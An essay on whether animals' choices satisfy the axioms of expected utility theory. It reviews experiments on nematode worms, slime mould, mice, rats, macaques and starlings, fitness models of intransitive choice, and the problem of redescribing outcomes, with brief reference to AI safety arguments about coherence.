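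The cause was an interaction between the odours. A moderate background of diacetyl turned the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole into repulsion, while a background of trimethylthiazole left their attraction to diacetyl unchanged. Mutants lacking the diacetyl receptor in one pair of sensory neurons remained attracted to trimethylthiazole even when diacetyl was present. So a normal worm's attraction to trimethylthiazole depends on what else the worm can smell, and a single fixed number for each odour can't describe that.

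### Adding something to the menu

Regularity requires that adding an option to a menu does not make an existing option more likely to be chosen. A stricter condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to stay the same whatever else is available. Neither is one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but both concern whether an animal values options on a stable scale. An animal that scored each option separately and chose the one with the highest score would satisfy regularity, even if its scores varied from one occasion to the next, as long as the variation didn't depend on the menu.

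The worms failed both conditions. When Iwanir and colleagues offered isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl and plain buffer, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When they replaced the buffer with trimethylthiazole, about twice as many went to diacetyl as to isoamyl alcohol, and only about 10% chose trimethylthiazole. Adding the third odour also raised the proportion choosing diacetyl from below half to above half. However, the third odour changed the air through which the worms had to smell the other two, which may have affected their choices.

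Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman (2011) tested the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which is a single giant cell and not an animal. They offered it patches of food that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which it avoids. Its preferences were transitive, but adding a poorer option increased its preference for one of the others. Context can therefore affect choices in an organism without neurons, so this kind of failure to maximise expected utility need not reflect anything peculiar to brains.

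Mice did much better in Rivalan, Winter and Nachev's *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (2017). The experimenters kept groups of mice in a cage with four water dispensers, each of which read an electronic tag under the mouse's skin and could follow a different schedule for each mouse. One experiment varied the volume of the reward, from 6 to 22 microlitres, and the other varied the chance of getting a fixed amount, from 20% to 80%. Fifteen mice completed the tests, making an average of 585 visits to the dispensers in each 18-hour session. The experimenters ignored the first 250 visits, to give the mice time to learn, and swapped the positions of the two best dispensers the next day in case a mouse preferred one corner.

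The mice did not significantly violate transitivity, regularity or the independence of irrelevant alternatives. With only 15 mice, this doesn't prove that there were no violations, but 15 of the 16 comparisons relevant to moderate and strong transitivity at least went in the direction transitivity predicts.

Rivalan and colleagues think the simplicity of the choices matters. Their options differed in only one respect, whereas almost all earlier violations had come from options that differed in several. The bees had to weigh nectar against depth, the jays raisins against distance, and the slime mould food against light. A mouse that prefers more water to less, and a higher chance of water to a lower one, never has to make such a trade-off. The experiment is good evidence that mice can rank quantities consistently, but doubts about whether animals have a single scale of value are more likely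 to concern trade-offs.

### How a worm can pass a test of utility maximisation

*C. elegans* has also passed a version of a test designed for trade-offs. The test comes from revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer what people prefer from what they buy. According to the theory, someone who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that the first is at least as good to her.

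Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend on fruit each day. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and she buys two apples and three oranges. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and she buys three apples and two oranges. Tuesday's basket would have cost her only $7 on Monday, leaving a dollar for another apple. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she must prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. But Monday's basket would also have cost only $7 on Tuesday, so by the same reasoning she must prefer Tuesday's. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can account for both purchases.

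The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one, along with longer loops through several baskets. A set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when the choices maximise some utility function. The experimenter can therefore test the choices without guessing the function in advance or knowing why the shopper likes oranges.

In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) gave the worm a budget of throat contractions. They held it by the middle of its body at the border between two streams of liquid, one carrying bacteria on which worms grow quickly and the other carrying bacteria on which they grow less well. The worm could swing its head into either stream and feed for 12 minutes, while electrodes counted its contractions. Each contraction takes in roughly the same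 volume of liquid, so halving the density of a food doubles the contractions needed to eat the same amount, which is equivalent to doubling its price. A contraction used in one stream can't be used in the other.

The experimenters used seven combinations of density. Worms that had previously eaten both foods, and worms that had not, chose without violating GARP. Both groups ate more of a food when its price fell, and they spent most of their contractions on the worse food when the better one was thin enough. A formula that economists often apply to human consumers also fitted the choices well:

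U = (βH^ρ + (1 − β)M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here H and M are the amounts of the better and the worse food, β is the weight on the better food, and ρ reflects how easily one food can replace the other. Both β and ρ were higher in worms with experience of the two foods, so a worm's function can change with experience.

Passing the test on these seven combinations was easy, however. Katzen and colleagues calculated that a chooser who divided its feeding at random would pass 87% of the time, compared with only 6% on a standard set of eleven combinations. They did not run the worms on that harder set, but used curves fitted to the seven results to predict the worms' choices, and estimated that the worms would pass with a probability of at least 98%. This is encouraging, but it assumes that the fitted curves would also hold for combinations no worm had faced.

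Each worm also saw only one combination, so the experimenters had to test the average choices of groups, not the consistency of any individual. Group averages can look consistent even when individual choices are not. If every worm divided its feeding at random, the group would spend about half its contractions on each food at every price, and an even split at every price satisfies GARP. The real worms responded to prices, so they were clearly not choosing at random, but we still can't tell how often a single worm would contradict itself.

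The worm swallowed at about the same rate in both streams, and ate more of one food mainly by keeping its head in that stream for longer. Katzen and colleagues prove that a chooser between two foods will satisfy GARP if it always spends a larger share of its budget on a food as that food's relative price falls. A worm can follow this rule just by bending its head further towards the richer side. Like the toy car that steers towards light, the worm can behave as if it were maximising something without representing any utilities.

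The same species can pass this test and still prefer three odours in a circle because the two experiments tested different choices. Katzen and colleagues used one pair of foods and varied only their amounts, so they could not have found a cycle among three different kinds of thing. Iwanir and colleagues searched thousands of triples for exceptions, then adjusted the doses to make one exception as clear as possible. Their worms also mostly followed a ranking. One utility function may describe a worm well when it chooses between two bacteria and fail when a third odour alters how it responds to the others, so neither experiment supports a general claim about the worm's preferences.

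The original test also included only benefits and one kind of drawback. *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* (Millet, Faumont and colleagues, 2025) has since described choices that resemble effort discounting, in which a reward loses value as the work needed to get it increases. A utility function can include effort as well as food, so this behaviour would not in itself make the worms' choices inconsistent.

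### Animals that gamble

None of the worm experiments involved probabilities, so even perfect consistency with GARP would not show that the worm maximises *expected* utility. An expected-utility maximiser must also satisfy the independence axiom, which is the axiom people are best known for breaking.

The early animal evidence came from the 1980s, when Raymond Battalio, John Kagel and Don MacDonald gave rats what economists call a common ratio test. As in the jay's choices between raisins, the chances of both rewards fell by the same proportion. Some of the rats' preferences shifted in ways that violate the independence axiom. Critics have suggested, however, that the rats had not learned the odds well enough.

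Rats can respond sensibly to risk. In *The rat frontal orienting field dynamically encodes value for economic decisions under risk*, rats heard a tone that indicated the size of a lottery prize, then chose between the lottery and a certain reward. They chose the lottery more often as its average payout rose, and seldom chose it when its prize was smaller than the certain reward. Nineteen of the 22 rats were risk-averse, meaning they treated the two options as equal only when the lottery paid more on average. Risk aversion of this kind is compatible with the axioms, for the same reason that a cautious jay can satisfy them.

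Other results fit expected utility less well. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people depart from expected utility by giving too much weight to small probabilities, judging outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and minding losses more than they enjoy equal gains. Constantinople, Piet and Brody (2019), in *An Analysis of Decision Under Risk in Rats*, found many of the same tendencies in rats, including a distorted weighting of probabilities. If an animal treats a 10% chance as more than half as good as a 20% chance, but a 50% chance as only half as good as certainty, then reducing the probabilities of both options by the same factor can reverse its preference.

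*Lateral orbitofrontal cortex promotes trial-by-trial learning of risky, but not spatial, biases* reports that rats were also more likely to gamble again after winning a gamble, although each trial was independent of the last. Losing a gamble had no such effect. Constantinople and colleagues reproduced both the distorted weights and the effects of recent trials with a model in which the rat keeps updating the value of each action. An experimenter who pools thousands of trials may therefore be averaging over preferences that keep shifting slightly. A rat's attitude to risk may also depend on the kind of risk. *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events*, by Degoulet, Willem and colleagues, describes rats that almost completely avoided rare, extreme losses but only partly sought rare, very large gains.

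*Risky choice* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz, 2022) tested independence much more thoroughly in three male rhesus macaques. A monkey moved a joystick towards one of two gambles on a screen. The height of each bar showed an amount of juice or water, and its length showed the chance of getting it. The prizes were nothing, 0.25 ml and 0.5 ml. The monkeys had more than 10,000 training trials, so ignorance of the odds is a less likely explanation than it was for the rats. The same laboratory had already found that monkeys complied with the continuity axiom.

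Each monkey did 18 common ratio tests and 18 common consequence tests. In a common consequence test, the experimenter removes the same chance of the same prize from both options. For example, a monkey might first choose between 0.25 ml for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of 0.5 ml, a 50% chance of 0.25 ml and a 20% chance of nothing. Replacing a 50% chance of 0.25 ml with nothing in both options leaves a choice between a 50% chance of 0.25 ml and a 30% chance of 0.5 ml. An expected-utility maximiser that prefers the certain drink in the first choice must prefer the 50% chance of 0.25 ml in the second.

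The monkeys' preferences clearly reversed in only 9 of the 108 tests (8%), and 8 of those 9 were from one monkey. But in 50 tests (46%), their preferences became significantly stronger or weaker without reversing.

Not all of these smaller changes break the axiom. Scaling down the chances in the jay's choice left the ranking of its options unchanged but shrank the gap between their expected utilities from 0.1 to 0.02. A jay that makes more mistakes when options are nearly equal would choose the better option less reliably in the second pair, even if it respected independence. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues therefore treat such changes as clear violations only in the common consequence tests, where the gap should stay the same. The monkeys' preferences changed significantly in 22 of those 54 tests (41%).

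Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, explained the changes better than expected utility did. It replaces each probability with a weight. For the monkey with most of the reversals, the fitted weights are about 0.81 for a 50% chance, 0.36 for a 20% chance and 0.14 for a 10% chance. If 0.5 ml has a utility of 1 for this monkey, 0.25 ml has a utility of about 0.5. A 50% chance of 0.5 ml is then worth 0.81, so the monkey should choose it over a certain 0.25 ml, which is worth 0.5. If both chances fall to a fifth of what they were, a 10% chance of 0.5 ml is worth 0.14 and a 20% chance of 0.25 ml is worth 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18, so the monkey should reverse its choice and take the smaller prize.

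Expected utility was still a fairly good approximation. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues compared the models on a standard score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for extra parameters, so lower is better. Moving from average payouts to expected utility lowered the score by about 55, 26 and 101 points for the three monkeys. Adding probability weights lowered it by only another 9, 4 and 5. The extra improvement was statistically reliable, but most of the total improvement came without giving up independence. Prospect theory may not be the final description either, since *Dynamic prospect theory* (2023) reports that monkeys' gambles systematically violate it too.

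### People and the Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that have troubled defenders of expected utility ever since. In the usual version, a person first chooses between:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

and then between:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of nothing
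- D: a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing

Many people choose A and D. They would rather not risk leaving with nothing when they could be certain of a fortune, but when they will probably get nothing either way, they prefer the larger prize.

No assignment of utilities allows both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, and $1 million and $5 million have utilities *u* and *v*, then choosing A over B requires *u* to be greater than 0.10*v* + 0.89*u*, so 0.11*u* must be greater than 0.10*v*. Choosing D over C requires 0.10*v* to be greater than 0.11*u*. Like the monkeys' test, this is a common consequence test, because replacing an 89% chance of $1 million with nothing turns A into C and B into D.

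Kahneman and Tversky tried a version with smaller prizes in their 1979 paper. In the first choice 82% of people took the certain amount, and in the second 83% took the larger prize. 61% did both. Other experiments have found a weaker effect, no effect, or the opposite effect, and some people comply with the axiom throughout.

Most of the macaques' significant changes, 41 out of 50, went in the opposite direction to those of Allais's subjects, towards the riskier option in the first choice and the safer one in the second. But the macaques had faced a much wider range of probabilities than human subjects usually do. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues used the monkeys' results to predict what the monkeys would have chosen in 39 human experiments. The predicted direction matched the human one in 82% of cases, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common direction. This suggests that monkeys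 and people respond to risk in related ways, though it relies on predictions about gambles the monkeys never saw.

So if breaking the independence axiom shows that a macaque has no values, it shows the same about most of the people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, while a participant who happened to choose A and C does have values. Hardly anyone would accept this. Someone who chooses A and D plainly cares about the money, and a thirsty monkey can care about juice however it responds to a 10% chance of getting some.

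This defeats the coherence objection in its strict form, but the objector could accept that people fail the test and say that they have values for another reason, such as their ability to reflect. Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped to develop expected utility theory, made the Allais choices himself when he first saw them, then decided that he had made a mistake and changed his answer. A macaque can't review its gambles and correct them in this way. The objector might therefore say that having values requires being able to notice an inconsistency and wanting to correct it.

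Yet many people who break the independence axiom do not want to change their choices. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) showed people arguments for and against the axiom, and most of those who had broken it kept their original choices. They may have been confused, or they may have cared about certainty in a way the axiom does not allow. In either case, it would be odd to conclude that they had no values.

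## Are the inconsistencies real, or do they come from how the choices are described?

An animal's choices contradict each other only if the options and the animal's condition stay the same. A diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before a meal, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later is not inconsistent, because her appetite has changed. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) uses this example to cast doubt on much of the evidence that animals choose inconsistently. Experimenters can tell a person what is on offer, but an animal has to learn by trying each option many times. If the options are food, animals trained on different sets of options may also differ in how well fed they are.

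### Starlings and their decoys

Schuck-Paim and colleagues trained wild-caught starlings to peck at coloured keys that each delivered a fixed amount of food after a fixed wait. They wanted to know how the birds would choose between a large reward and a quick one. A third key, the decoy, came in two versions, both with a worse ratio of food to waiting time.

| Option | Units of food | Wait | Units per second of waiting | Units per minute overall |
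|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick reward | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The last column includes the 60-second gap between trials. The two decoys look equally bad if only the wait for food counts, and that wait strongly influences what starlings prefer. But over a whole session the slow decoy yields four times as much food as the small one, so a bird trained with the slow decoy is better fed.

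A decoy might affect the birds' choices by contrast. On some theories of human choice, an option becomes more attractive when it is clearly better than another. The large reward gives the same amount of food as the slow decoy, but sooner, so the slow decoy should push the birds towards the large reward. If hunger matters instead, the small decoy should have the stronger effect. The large reward yields more food in the long run, and hungrier birds lose more by passing it up, so the birds with the small decoy, which are hungrier, should choose it more often than those with the slow decoy.

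The researchers first replaced the decoys with free food, giving ten starlings the amounts they would have got by taking one decoy or the other a quarter of the time. The birds chose the large reward more often when they got less free food (p < 0.008; chance alone would produce so big a difference less than 0.8% of the time). So changing how much they had eaten was enough to shift their preference.

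Twelve other starlings then trained with real decoys. For six of them, the researchers let the difference in food between the two treatments build up, and these birds tended to prefer the large reward more strongly with the small decoy (p = 0.06). The other six got extra food to even out that difference, and their preferences did not differ significantly between treatments (p = 0.68).

The uncorrected group also produced what looked like a violation of regularity. They chose the quick reward a larger share of the time when they had three options, including the slow decoy, than when they had two options during training with the small decoy (p = 0.049). But the birds were better fed in one case than the other. When the researchers compared choices from two and three options within the same treatment, they found no violations in either group. Having eaten from the decoy made a detectable difference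 to the birds' choices, but its presence on the panel did not.

Six birds per group is a small sample, and two of these results are close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so the experiment can't exclude a small contrast effect. But it is good evidence that the starlings had a state-dependent preference, one that varies with the animal's condition, and that an experimenter could easily have mistaken this for irrationality.

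The same may be true of some older results. In another of Waite's experiments, some gray jays first made 25 choices between one raisin and three, while others made 25 choices between two single raisins. Both groups then chose between one raisin a short way into a tube and three much further in. The jays that had only been offered single raisins were more willing to go for the three. Waite thought the earlier choices had biased how the jays judged the new ones. But the single-raisin group had collected only 25 raisins each to hoard, against about 62 for the others, so they had more to gain by taking a risk. Schuck-Paim and colleagues offer a similar account of hummingbirds that became keener on the richer of two artificial flowers once experimenters added a poorer third, since visits to the poorer flower would have slowed the birds' intake of energy.

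They offer these as possibilities and do not claim that state explains every inconsistency. State doesn't easily explain the cycles Yamada found when a monkey was sated throughout, although wavering might. It also doesn't explain the worms' circular preferences among three odours, which Iwanir and colleagues traced to individual sensory neurons.

### Three meanings of "rational"

Biologists, economists and philosophers often talk past each other about results like these because they use the word "rational" differently. Kacelnik, one of the starling researchers, distinguishes three senses in a chapter called *Meanings of Rationality* (2006):

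- *Sound reasoning.* Philosophers and psychologists usually call a belief or an action rational if good reasoning led to it.
- *Consistent choice.* Economists usually call choices rational if they fit together, whatever process produced them.
- *Fitness-maximising behaviour.* Biologists may call behaviour rational if it maximises inclusive fitness (success in passing on genes, including through relatives) across the circumstances in which the species evolved.

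A couple who think hard and decide not to have children may reason soundly and choose consistently while doing little for their fitness. A worm that bends its head towards the richer stream of food can choose consistently without reasoning. Consistency also places no limit on what an animal may want. As Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) point out in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, choices count as rational in the economist's sense if they maximise some utility, "no matter how bizarre".

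The coherence objection concerns only consistent choice, but it gets some of its appeal from the other two senses. Inconsistency in a person often comes from muddled thinking, and in an animal it might seem to be a sign of poor adaptation. But a well-adapted animal's choices need not fit a single scale, even if natural selection favours behaviour that maximises fitness and fitness is a single quantity.

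### Why a well-adapted bird might choose in a circle

In another 2007 paper, *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, Houston, McNamara and Steer model a forager that maximises its chance of surviving the winter in three environments, each of which offers two of three options. Its best choice depends on its energy reserves. With options A and B, for instance, it should take B whenever it has 38 or fewer of a possible 40 units. Across the three environments, its best choices violate transitivity, because an option affects what the forager can expect later even when the forager isn't using it. The option may serve as insurance against a run of bad luck.

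A much smaller model, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Imagine a bird with two days of winter left and enough fat to get through today. If it finds food today, it will have enough for tomorrow as well. If it doesn't, it must find food tomorrow or starve. Each day it visits one of two sites, and the same two sites are open on both days. The sites can be any two of these:

- a hedge, where there are no predators but only a 20% chance of finding food
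- a bird table, where a cat kills 10% of visitors and the rest always find food
- an open field, where hawks kill 20% of visitors and half of the rest find food

A bird that has eaten today can spend tomorrow safely in the hedge. A bird that hasn't should go to the table tomorrow, where its chance of surviving is 0.9. If the bird spends today in the hedge, it has a 0.2 chance of eating, so its chance of surviving both days is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. If it goes to the table today, its chance is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. It should therefore spend today in the hedge.

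The bird should choose the table, which is safer and more reliable. Going there on both days gives a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while starting in the field gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

A bird that hasn't eaten today does best in the field tomorrow, where its chance of surviving is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If it spends today in the hedge, its overall chance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it goes to the field today, its overall chance is 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.56, so it should choose the field.

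So the bird should choose the hedge over the table, the table over the field, and the field over the hedge. Hunger can't explain this, because the bird starts each time with the same amount of fat. The table is such a good fallback that the bird can risk trying the hedge first. The field is a poor fallback, so the bird needs to start looking for food there at once.

This bird maximises its chance of survival in every environment, and a bird that chose transitively would survive less often in at least one of them. An experimenter who recorded only the names of the sites would find a cycle in its choices, but the cycle disappears if "the hedge, with the table to fall back on" and "the hedge, with the field to fall back on" are treated as different options.

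The cycle also depends on the sites staying the same. If tomorrow's sites were unrelated to today's, each site would have a single value for the bird, and its choices would be transitive. Laboratory animals often meet a pair of options for only one trial, so an animal whose choices form a cycle there might be following a rule that works only outside the laboratory. Houston and his co-authors also discuss this kind of explanation. Selection acts on how well a rule performs overall, so a rule that performs well overall can still produce bad choices in some situations.

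McNamara and Houston later found, with Pete Trimmer, that selection can also favour violations of regularity. The University of Bristol's summary, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, compares a foraging animal to a developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose house A takes less time to renovate than house B, but she would still choose B if those were the only two on the market. If a third house, C, may also come up, it could be better to buy A, because she would be free sooner to buy C. An animal may face the same problem, since it can't catch a passing insect while it is opening a nut.

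### Fitness and pessimism

Selection may also favour breaking the independence axiom. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* (Price and Jones, 2020) begins with herders in northern Kenya who keep goats and camels. Goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, even allowing for droughts, but the herders prefer to keep both animals and shift towards camels as they get richer. A household that keeps only goats has a 0.4% chance of lasting in the long term, compared with nearly 70% for one with a mixed herd that is mostly camels.

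Average growth is misleading here because growth compounds from year to year. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and a family line triples in a good year and shrinks to a fifth of its size in a bad one. On average it multiplies by 1.6 each year. But one good year and one bad year leave it at 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its original size, while a line that grows by a steady 20% reaches 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. A single year with no survivors also ends a line, however good its other years are.

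Price and Jones argue that an animal can't aim directly at long-run growth, because that growth happens over more than a lifetime. It can only pursue nearer goals, such as being full or feeling secure. In their model, these goals reflect how food affects survival and reproduction at the time, but they don't account for fluctuations between years. The animal can make up for this by being pessimistic about probabilities.

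The model ranks the outcomes of a gamble from best to worst and uses a weighting function *w* to replace θ, the chance of getting a given outcome or a better one, with *w*(θ). An animal is pessimistic if *w*(θ) is never greater than θ. If *w*(0.5) = 0.4, for example, an animal with an even chance of plenty or hunger gives plenty a weight of 0.4 and hunger the remaining 0.6. Pessimistic weighting can also produce the choices that Allais described. An animal could therefore break the independence axiom because doing so served its fitness.

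Whether this explains any actual animal's choices is less clear. The macaque with the most preference reversals overweighted chances of 10%, 20% and 50%, so it was optimistic about getting the juice. This means we can't assume that evolution explains every case in which an animal weights probabilities oddly. It isn't a decisive counterexample, though, because the best degree of pessimism depends on the gambles a species has faced, and macaques did not evolve with gambles shown as bars on a screen.

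### If every difference counts

The starlings and the imaginary winter bird both look consistent once we describe their options in more detail. The trouble is that this method can make any choices look consistent. The jay broke the independence axiom by choosing two certain raisins over a 50% chance of five, but a 10% chance of five over a 20% chance of two. Both choices can maximise expected utility if getting nothing after turning down two certain raisins counts as a separate outcome, worse than merely getting nothing. They do so if, for example, five raisins have a utility of 1, two raisins 0.45, nothing 0, and nothing after turning down a certainty −0.2.

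In the first choice, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4, so the jay should take the two raisins, which are worth 0.45. In the second, a 10% chance of five is worth 0.10 and a 20% chance of two is worth 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, so it should take the chance of five. With these values, the jay maximises expected utility in both choices. Perhaps it does hate to miss out on a sure thing, but the only reason we have given for thinking so is that this assumption makes its choices fit the theory.

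The same trick works for any behaviour. We can treat an outcome as an entire history of the world, including everything the animal does. We then assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the animal does what it would in fact do in each situation, and 0 to every other history. The animal's behaviour guarantees it the maximum utility of 1, so it is an expected-utility maximiser, even if it only twitches at random. It is even simpler to assign every history the same utility, since every behaviour then maximises expected utility.

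If we can redescribe an animal's choices however we like, the coherence objection fails, because no animal could ever be incoherent. But we would learn nothing about what animals value, because the utility function we constructed for the animal would only repeat what it did. A stone that lies still would also maximise a utility function constructed this way.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction to question the argument that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue goals because incoherent agents do worse by their own standards and coherent agents maximise expected utility. Shah replied that if any behaviour, even twitching, maximises some utility function, then we can't predict anything about what a system will do from knowing only that it maximises expected utility.

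Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that every behaviour is compatible with maximising some utility function. She replies that a pressure towards coherence could still make some behaviours more likely without making any impossible, and that whether a creature is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on ones an observer could invent for it. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy sitting there. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will let the other drive. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second contains a conflict, and that conflict is likely to make a difference later.

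This is a good answer to someone who says that a twitching animal must want to twitch. If it wants food and its twitches keep knocking the food away, it has a problem, whatever utility function we use to describe it. An animal may be unable to notice and correct such a problem, but Grace suggests that selection and competition could also favour coherence, because incoherent creatures waste effort. She adds that the pressure can't be very strong, given how reliably people still make the Allais choices. Selection against waste also wouldn't make the winter bird's choices transitive, because the bird wastes nothing by choosing in a circle.

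Grace's reply also requires the animal to have preferences that are distinct from its behaviour, and she admits that it isn't obvious what these would be. She thinks the coherence arguments may not apply to a creature that has only a tendency to twitch and nothing inside it that resembles a preference. An observer can't tell from an animal's choices alone whether it is such a creature.

### Which differences should count?

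The philosopher John Broome discusses this problem for human beings in *Weighing Goods* (1991). One of his characters, Maurice, prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. Maurice can say that his preferences aren't circular, because staying at home when he could visit Rome is a different option from staying at home when he could go mountaineering.

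Broome doesn't think that people can always remove an inconsistency by redescribing the outcomes. He proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice is consistent if cowardice is a good reason to avoid staying at home, because he then faces two kinds of staying at home. Otherwise he faces only one kind, and his preferences are circular. By this rule, twitching left at noon and twitching right at noon are the same outcome unless there is some reason to care which way one twitches.

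Broome's test is hard to apply to a jay. We would have to decide whether it could be rational for a jay to find getting nothing worse if it had turned down a certain reward than if it hadn't. A person might have a reason to, because regret is unpleasant. Whether the jay has one depends on whether missing out bothers it. But we were fitting a utility function to find out what matters to the jay, and we would already have to know part of that to apply the test.

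A biologist could replace reasons with fitness, and count a difference between outcomes only if it affects survival or reproduction. This distinguishes food eaten when hungry from food eaten when full, and the hedge with a good fallback from the hedge with a poor one. It also avoids any assumption about what the animal wants, but this is a flaw as well as an advantage, because what an animal wants can differ from what spreads its genes.

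A weaker requirement is that the animal can detect the difference. Schuck-Paim and colleagues checked that their starlings could tell the amounts of food apart by confirming that the birds chose two units over one and five over two when the waits were equal. This requirement excludes the utility function for the twitching creature, since no animal can distinguish every possible history of the world. But animals can detect many differences they don't care about. A starling can tell a red key from a green one, but that gives us no reason to think that food from a red key is a different outcome for it.

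The starling experiment suggests a better test for whether to count something as a separate outcome. "Food when hungry" passes because the researchers could vary hunger independently of the decoy. By doing so, they produced the shift in preference without a decoy and removed it with the decoy still present. The description also fitted two findings it was not introduced to explain. When feeding was not evened out, the birds' preference for the large reward rose more steeply over a session with the small decoy than with the slow one (p = 0.006), as expected if the difference in food eaten was growing. The birds were also slower to start pecking when they were better fed. There is much less support for counting "food after a decoy" as a separate outcome. If the decoy itself had changed what the food was worth to the birds, the effect should have persisted when the researchers evened out the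 feeding, but they found no sign that it did.

So we can test any redescription by checking whether it predicts choices other than the ones that prompted it. If the jay does dislike missing a sure thing, that dislike should affect its other choices. For instance, the jay might avoid a perch where it had often turned down guaranteed raisins and got nothing, even if it had got just as many raisins there as on another perch. If nothing like this happened, we would have little reason to keep the extra outcome. The utility function for the twitching creature fails this test more completely, because nobody can write it down in enough detail to predict the next twitch.

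A claim in *Irrational choice and the value of information* seems best understood in the same way. The paper defends modelling animals as maximisers because we can improve the models by studying where they fail. That is reasonable when the improved model makes new predictions that could be wrong. If the model has only been adjusted to fit the failure, it is no better than the −0.2 we gave to the disappointed jay.

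A test of prediction doesn't require a prior list of what the animal values. It does assume that those values are steady enough to affect more than one choice, which most people would accept as part of what valuing means. But the test can accept too many ways of describing the outcomes. Worms, for example, seek trimethylthiazole alone but avoid it when diacetyl is around. If we count trimethylthiazole with and without diacetyl as different outcomes, the worm's preferences no longer form a circle, and the description predicts where worms will crawl. But the diacetyl might only interfere with the worm's sense of smell, in which case the worm has a single preference and is avoiding the trimethylthiazole by mistake. Both accounts predict the same crawling in the dish, so counting more worms there wouldn't tell us which is right.

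## What is left of utility when an animal's choices break the axioms?

Some inconsistencies remain even when we describe the options as carefully as we can. For example, removing the same chance of the same drink from both gambles shifted the macaques' preferences. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem needs all four axioms to produce a single utility function, so it doesn't apply to these animals. But an animal that breaks one axiom may satisfy the rest, and how much of a utility function we can recover depends on which axiom it breaks.

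### Giving up one axiom

Suppose a hen has no settled ranking of a dust bath and a perch, which violates completeness. A single utility function would have to give the dust bath a higher number than the perch, a lower one or the same one, and all three would be wrong. We can instead use a set of functions and say that the hen prefers one thing to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher number. The set might contain two functions that both give grain 10 and bare floor 0. One gives the dust bath 6 and the perch 3, while the other gives the dust bath 4 and the perch 7. Both put grain first and bare floor last, so the hen does too. An 80% chance of grain, with bare floor otherwise, has an expected utility of 8 on both functions, so the hen also prefers that gamble to either the dust bath or the perch. But the functions rank the dust bath and the perch in opposite orders, so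 the hen prefers neither to the other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests similar tools for people with incomplete preferences, such as giving each option a range of utilities or several separate scores.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent, and an experimenter could test which is true of the hen. If the hen were indifferent, a slightly better perch should tip it towards perching. But if it has no preference, it may keep splitting its choices evenly, because a perch worth 3.5 on one function and 7.5 on the other is still below the dust bath on the first and above it on the second. The hen would have to notice the improvement, so the experimenter should also check that it reliably chooses the better perch over the old one.

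An animal that refused even a tiny chance of death, no matter how much food it could gain, would break the continuity axiom. Two numbers, one for safety and one for food, might still represent its preferences if it always compared safety first and used food only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. Few animals can be much like this, since most take some risk whenever they go out to feed.

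If an animal breaks only the independence axiom, we can often still assign a utility to each outcome, but we have to replace the probabilities with weights, as for the macaques. This makes the utilities harder to measure. In the earlier example, two raisins had a utility of 0.6 because the jay was indifferent between having them for certain and a 60% chance of five. If the jay gives a 60% chance a weight of only 0.5, two raisins have a utility of 0.5 instead. We can't work out both the weight and the utility from a single indifference.

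An experimenter can get round this by using the same odds in every gamble. Suppose the jay is indifferent between these two gambles:

- an even chance of five raisins or two
- an even chance of eight raisins or one

Suppose it is also indifferent between these:

- an even chance of eight raisins or two
- an even chance of twelve raisins or one

In both comparisons, the jay loses one raisin when it is unlucky and gets a larger prize when it is lucky. It gives an even chance the same weight in both, whatever that weight is, so the step from five raisins to eight must be worth as much to it as the step from eight to twelve. We can therefore still find a scale of utility when independence fails, though we need more gambles to do so.

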